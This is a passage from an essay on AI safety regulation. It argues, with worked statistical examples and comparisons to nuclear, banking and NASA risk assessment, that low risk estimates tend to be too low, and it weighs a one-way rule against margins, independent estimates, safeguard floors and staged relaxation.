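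These examples show that risk estimates do not always err low, but they do not cancel out the underestimates. Most comparisons that don't start from an accident still point towards underestimation, by a factor of about seven to ten for the process plants and less than two for the German loans. For American reactors in the 1970s, the factor was about 20 without Three Mile Island, or 46 on the NRC's count, which included it. The error was almost zero for American reactors since 1980. Ratios in the hundreds or thousands come from cases that became known because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to the typical error.

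The typical error is also an imperfect guide for deciding whether to grant a relaxation, because people ask for one when their estimate is low, and in the German data the lowest estimates were too low by a factor of about nine.

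## Does the record justify a one-way rule?

If risk estimates were consistently ten times too low, a regulator could multiply each one by ten and keep using them. Anyone who wants to forbid loosening altogether has to explain why that correction would not be enough. One reason is that the lowest of many estimates tend to be ones that underestimated the risk. This selection effect probably explains part of the German banks' errors.

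### Why low estimates tend to be too low

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to err in its favour. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

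A developer that asks for lighter safeguards has one model whose risk estimate falls below a limit, rather than several options from which it picks the best. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) extends the result to this situation. It shows that people systematically overvalue uncertain prospects that they accept because an estimate passed a threshold. A model that qualifies on a low risk estimate will therefore tend to be more dangerous than estimated.

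To gauge the size of the effect, suppose that among models past a capability threshold, the typical risk without strict safeguards is 1 in 1,000 per year, and about two-thirds of models lie between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. (The base-10 logarithm of the risk is normal with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.) The analysts' estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The tolerance is 1 in 10,000, and the analysts estimate a new model's risk at 1 in 100,000.

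The estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be low because this model is unusually safe or because the analysts underestimated its risk. Since risk varies between models as much as the estimates err, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the typical risk of 1 in 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. This gives 1 in 10,000, which equals the tolerance, so there is a 50% chance that the true risk exceeds it. More generally, if the estimate is 10ᵉ, the base-10 logarithm of the true risk has a mean of (*e* − 3)/2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If estimates are also typically five times too low, the chance that this model exceeds the tolerance rises to 69%.

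Averaged over the whole distribution, the risk is about 1 in 2,700. This is worse than the even odds suggest because the true risk could be many times the tolerance but can't fall below zero. If a regulator allowed looser requirements whenever the estimate was below the tolerance, about 240 of every 1,000 such models would qualify, and about 130 of those would have a true risk above the tolerance.

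Even if every analyst is honest, a developer can make this worse by commissioning three independent estimates and submitting the lowest. By Smith and Winkler's figure, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. With errors of this size, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so the submitted estimate will typically be about seven times too low.

Selection also distorts high estimates. In the same example, an estimate of 1 in 10 would suggest a true risk of about 1 in 100, so a one-way rule would sometimes require extra safeguards that are not needed. Since selection is a reason to distrust extreme estimates in both directions, defenders of the rule need another reason to act on only the high ones.

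### When the argument itself is wrong

The example assumed that analysts know roughly how large their errors are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the possibility that the whole argument behind an estimate is unsound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

An analyst's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument holds. Suppose this probability is 1 in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

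A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), for instance, replaces some figures in their paper on the optimizer's curse because of a simulation error, though the qualitative results stand.

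Ord and colleagues' main test case is particle physics. Before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimate. Five years after the collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held up. This case shows that an argument for safety can be flawed without a catastrophe being likely.

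*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A court deciding whether to stop an experiment can't use a number like that without some idea of how often the arguments behind such numbers are wrong.

The invented bioweapons estimate was 1 in 50,000 per year. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the analysts' argument is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000118, or about 1 in 8,500, which exceeds the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. Refining the same argument cannot bring the total below 1 in 10,000, even if the analysts lower their estimate to 1 in a billion, because the chance that the argument is unsound contributes that much by itself.

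Ord and colleagues accept that unknown flaws in an ordinary estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt pushes the probability up. They still think small probabilities can be calculated, since people run lotteries successfully.

Their remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider did this for black holes. Theory predicts that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and they would have to lose it to be dangerous when black holes made by cosmic rays are harmless. Even if they lost it, the survival of very dense stars implies that they would grow too slowly to matter. In the bioweapons case, if a second, independent argument also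 had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that both fail would be 1 in 100, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 34,000.

This works only if the arguments are separate, and the NRC's arguments at Davis-Besse were not. Even so, the possibility that an argument is unsound is a reason to require a second line of evidence, and a ban on using risk estimates to loosen requirements would make that evidence irrelevant.

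### Unequal and irreversible losses

The best reason to treat high and low estimates differently is that the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. An unnecessary filter costs money and turns away honest researchers, while the lack of a necessary one could lead to thousands of deaths. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before Challenger, argues that when the possible loss is very large, a low probability is enough to justify precautions. It also defends using imprecise, contested expert probabilities, because decision-makers often have nothing better and can't avoid the decision. But that defence counts against the one-way rule, because if rough probabilities are informative enough to justify caution, they can hardly be worthless whenever they are low.

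To include unequal losses in the worked example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and safeguards costing $100 million a year would prevent almost all of the risk. The safeguards are worth having if the risk without them exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year. With an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the average true risk was about 1 in 2,700, so dropping the safeguards would save $100 million a year but add about $380 million a year in expected losses. With an estimate of 1 in 10 million, the average true risk would be about 1 in 27,000 and the added expected losses about $38 million a year, so dropping the safeguards would be worthwhile on these assumptions.

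The worse the possible catastrophe, the lower the risk estimate must be to justify relaxing a requirement, but for any finite loss, some estimate is low enough. The claim that the loss is so large that any probability is too high faces an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, because it would prohibit almost anything that anybody claimed might end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI development in general, but it doesn't apply to a request for relaxation, which rests on an estimate that the risk in question is tiny.

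The case for waiting to drop safeguards is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because a developer can still drop them next year but nobody can undo a pandemic. But waiting is valuable mainly because people may learn something in the meantime and act on it. A permanent one-way rule would stop them from acting on a low estimate, however much they had learned.

Loosening some safeguards is also harder to reverse than loosening others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore a filter within hours of noticing a problem, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied. An argument from irreversibility therefore supports a much stricter rule for security than for filters.

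### What a permanent ban would cost

Fixed thresholds contain mistakes too, and a one-way rule would make some of them harder to correct. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies which set thresholds without estimating risk may accept much more danger from one capability than from another, and so put their safety effort in the wrong place. Suppose a team has only enough people to either maintain a filter that lowers the annual risk of disaster by 1 in a million or build a protection that lowers it by 1 in 10,000. Under a one-way rule, the team must keep maintaining the filter and can't build the better protection until the company finds more people.

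Any argument that a threshold is too strict implies that the risk below some higher level is acceptable, even if it gives no number. This weakens the defense that the rule blocks only risk estimates and that regulators could still correct a threshold on other grounds, for example if experiments showed that the capability gave attackers no practical help. Forbidding all such arguments would make mistakenly strict thresholds permanent, but allowing them would let developers rewrite the threshold instead of submitting an estimate, as Anthropic did in May 2026.

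It isn't clear that threshold verdicts are much more reliable than risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues think they are, because testers can examine a model's abilities directly. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The statement that a lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to use scored 1.23 on average. A similar statement about capability thresholds and the limits of model evaluations scored 1.21. The experts were rating how serious each problem was, not the size of the errors, so this doesn't refute Koessler and colleagues. It does suggest that the experts would not regard a capability verdict as solid ground. (Participants from the private sector worried less about evaluations than the others did.)

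The most direct reply to the selection argument is that a known bias can be corrected. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what is known about similar cases, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the worked example, this moved the estimate of 1 in 100,000 halfway towards the typical risk. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician recalls co-writing a paper that used the same kind of analysis, published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

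The typical risk is hard to know for AI. A bank can estimate it from past defaults and a rocket engineer from past launches, but AI has no comparable record. The table shows how much the answer depends on the typical risk when everything else in the example stays the same.

| Typical risk among similar models | Chance that a model estimated at 1 in 100,000 exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 76% |
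| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% |

The correction therefore moves much of the disagreement from the estimate to the typical risk, which is also a guess. But a permanent ban also depends on a guess that similar models are so dangerous, or estimates so poor, that no estimate could ever be good enough.

### Margins, floors and other conditions

A regulator could instead let estimates loosen requirements only under certain conditions. The next table applies several such conditions to the original example, where the typical risk is 1 in 1,000 and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000. The estimates are unbiased, and the last column is for a model that only just qualifies.

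| Condition | Highest estimate that qualifies | Chance that the true risk exceeds the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within the tolerance | 1 in 10,000 | 76% |
| Margin factor of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 95% upper bound within the tolerance | 1 in 440,000 | 32% |
| Margin factor of 10, average of two independent estimates | 1 in 100,000 | 28% |
| Margin factor of 100 | 1 in a million | 24% |
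| Margin factor of 650 | 1 in 6.5 million | 10% |
| Margin factor of 10, plus a floor of safeguards that cut the risk tenfold | 1 in 100,000 | 8% |

A margin factor alone gives weak protection. To be 90% confident that the true risk is within the tolerance, a regulator would need an estimate about 650 times lower than the tolerance, because each tenfold cut in the estimate lowers the best guess of the true risk only about threefold. If estimates also tended to be five times too low, the factor would have to be about 3,200. The British nuclear regulator, whose limits Koessler and colleagues cite, regards a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, a hundredfold gap. In the example, a margin of that size still leaves a 24% chance that the true risk exceeds the tolerance.

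Very large margins also create the problem that Ord and colleagues identified. A developer that needs an estimate of 1 in 6.5 million will have to produce one, and at that level the chance that the argument behind it is unsound matters more than the estimate itself. Asking for better evidence would be more useful. If the analysts' typical error were a factor of three instead of ten, a margin of about a factor of 9 would give the same 90% confidence.

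NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has recommended a margin for similar reasons. In its report for 2014, the panel warned that PRA describes a mature design and that the first flights of NASA's new heavy rocket and Orion crew capsule could be significantly riskier than the "advertised" figure, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Criticizes Commercial Crew Program for Lack of Openness*. Benjamin and colleagues quote the panel's advice to keep "a healthy margin" between the result of a PRA and the minimum acceptable level of safety. A NASA handbook had already called for such a reserve. Benjamin and colleagues observe that projects routinely had to hold reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons did not require one for risk.

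They suggest margins that depend on how an organisation develops a system. These margins amount to a factor of about 2 for a new system whose developers put safety ahead of cost, face little time pressure and use no significantly new technology. The factor is about 5 when time pressure is significant, the technology is new, and cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety. It can reach 10 for a system developed in extreme haste and well beyond what its developers understand. Frontier AI plausibly belongs in one of the last two groups.

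A factor of 5 would put the invented estimate for bioweapons exactly at the tolerance. But these factors apply only to a thorough PRA, and no AI estimate is close to that thorough. They also correct for the typical error and don't provide high confidence. In the worked example, a factor of 5 would only cancel the fivefold bias, bringing the chance of exceeding the tolerance from 69% back to 50%.

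A margin also gives no protection if officials can change the tolerance. SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Minces No Words on "Accretion of Risk" in NASA Programs* reports that the panel's next annual report listed growth in the maximum acceptable probability of losing a crew among its worries. The panel later expected the companies building crew capsules to miss their limits on that probability. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Reiterates Need for Constancy of Purpose* reports that NASA would then have to decide whether to accept the estimated risk, "with its large uncertainties".

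An upper bound works like a margin that grows with the analysts' uncertainty, so developers benefit from producing better evidence. However, it covers only the uncertainty that analysts acknowledge, and the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study were certain that its stated range was too narrow. Even if analysts state their uncertainty correctly, a 95% bound in the example leaves a 32% chance that the true risk exceeds the tolerance, rather than 5%, because the bound isn't adjusted for selection. If the analysts thought their typical error was a factor of three when it was really ten, an estimate of 1 in 66,000 would pass, with a 55% chance that the true risk was above the tolerance.

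An independent estimator can remove the bias from a developer's interest in a low number, but not the effect of selection. A second estimate helps more, provided its errors are separate from those of the first. If half of the variation in the errors comes from shared data or assumptions, the 28% in the table rises to 41%. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

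The floor on safeguards does best in the table because it lowers the risk itself. If the remaining safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, that is worth as much as an estimate a hundred times lower. The floor also limits what a developer can gain from a low estimate, as the output floor does for banks. Someone still has to establish that the remaining safeguards are that effective, but that is much easier than estimating how many people will attempt an attack.

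Relaxing the rules in stages worked for twin-engine airliners because engines fail often enough for regulators to notice a bad trend. The same approach would reveal much less about biological attacks. In the invented case, the analysts expected two attempts a year. If the developer removed the strict filters for a tenth of its users for six months, it would expect to see 0.1 attempts if the analysts were right and one if their figure was ten times too low. The chance of seeing none would be 90% and 37% respectively, so a trial with no attempts would be only weak evidence for the analysts' figure, even if the developer noticed every attempt.

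### Which conditions AI developers can meet now

A floor is the most practical of these conditions today. Anthropic already promises one for known biological and chemical weapons, and testers can measure how well filters work by trying to get past them. But the floor has to cover every way of accessing the model, and Anthropic's filters were missing from its contractor platforms. Before relaxing anything above the floor, a developer should have to show that the floor is in place.

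Independent estimation is partly possible. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk assessments. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were worried that companies would downplay risks (1.44) and favoured having accredited third parties check whether models exceed thresholds (1.28). Getting access to the evidence is harder. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers. An outside estimator would need both, and regulators may have to make their own estimates.

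Estimates of catastrophic risk mostly can't meet the numerical conditions. Most of Anthropic's published grades are words rather than numbers, and its figures for novel weapons cover a very wide range. A credible upper bound would have to be higher than the top of that range, to allow for what the risk model leaves out. Developers also replace AI models too quickly for any one model to build up a long record.

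Staged relaxation is more promising for common harms. A developer could loosen a filter against routine fraud for a small share of users, measure the abuse and restore the filter if there was more than predicted. This would resemble the monitoring that the NRC requires under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Staged relaxation is least suited to security against the theft of model weights, because a single theft cannot be undone and may go undetected.

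A regulator that applied these conditions strictly would therefore refuse nearly every request involving safeguards against mass-casualty weapons today, much as it would under a one-way rule. The experts in the survey were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average score of 0.00, mainly because they considered current estimates unreliable. With conditions, developers would at least know what evidence could change a refusal and have a reason to collect it. Under a permanent ban, a developer would gain nothing by replacing a poor estimate with a good one unless the good one was higher.
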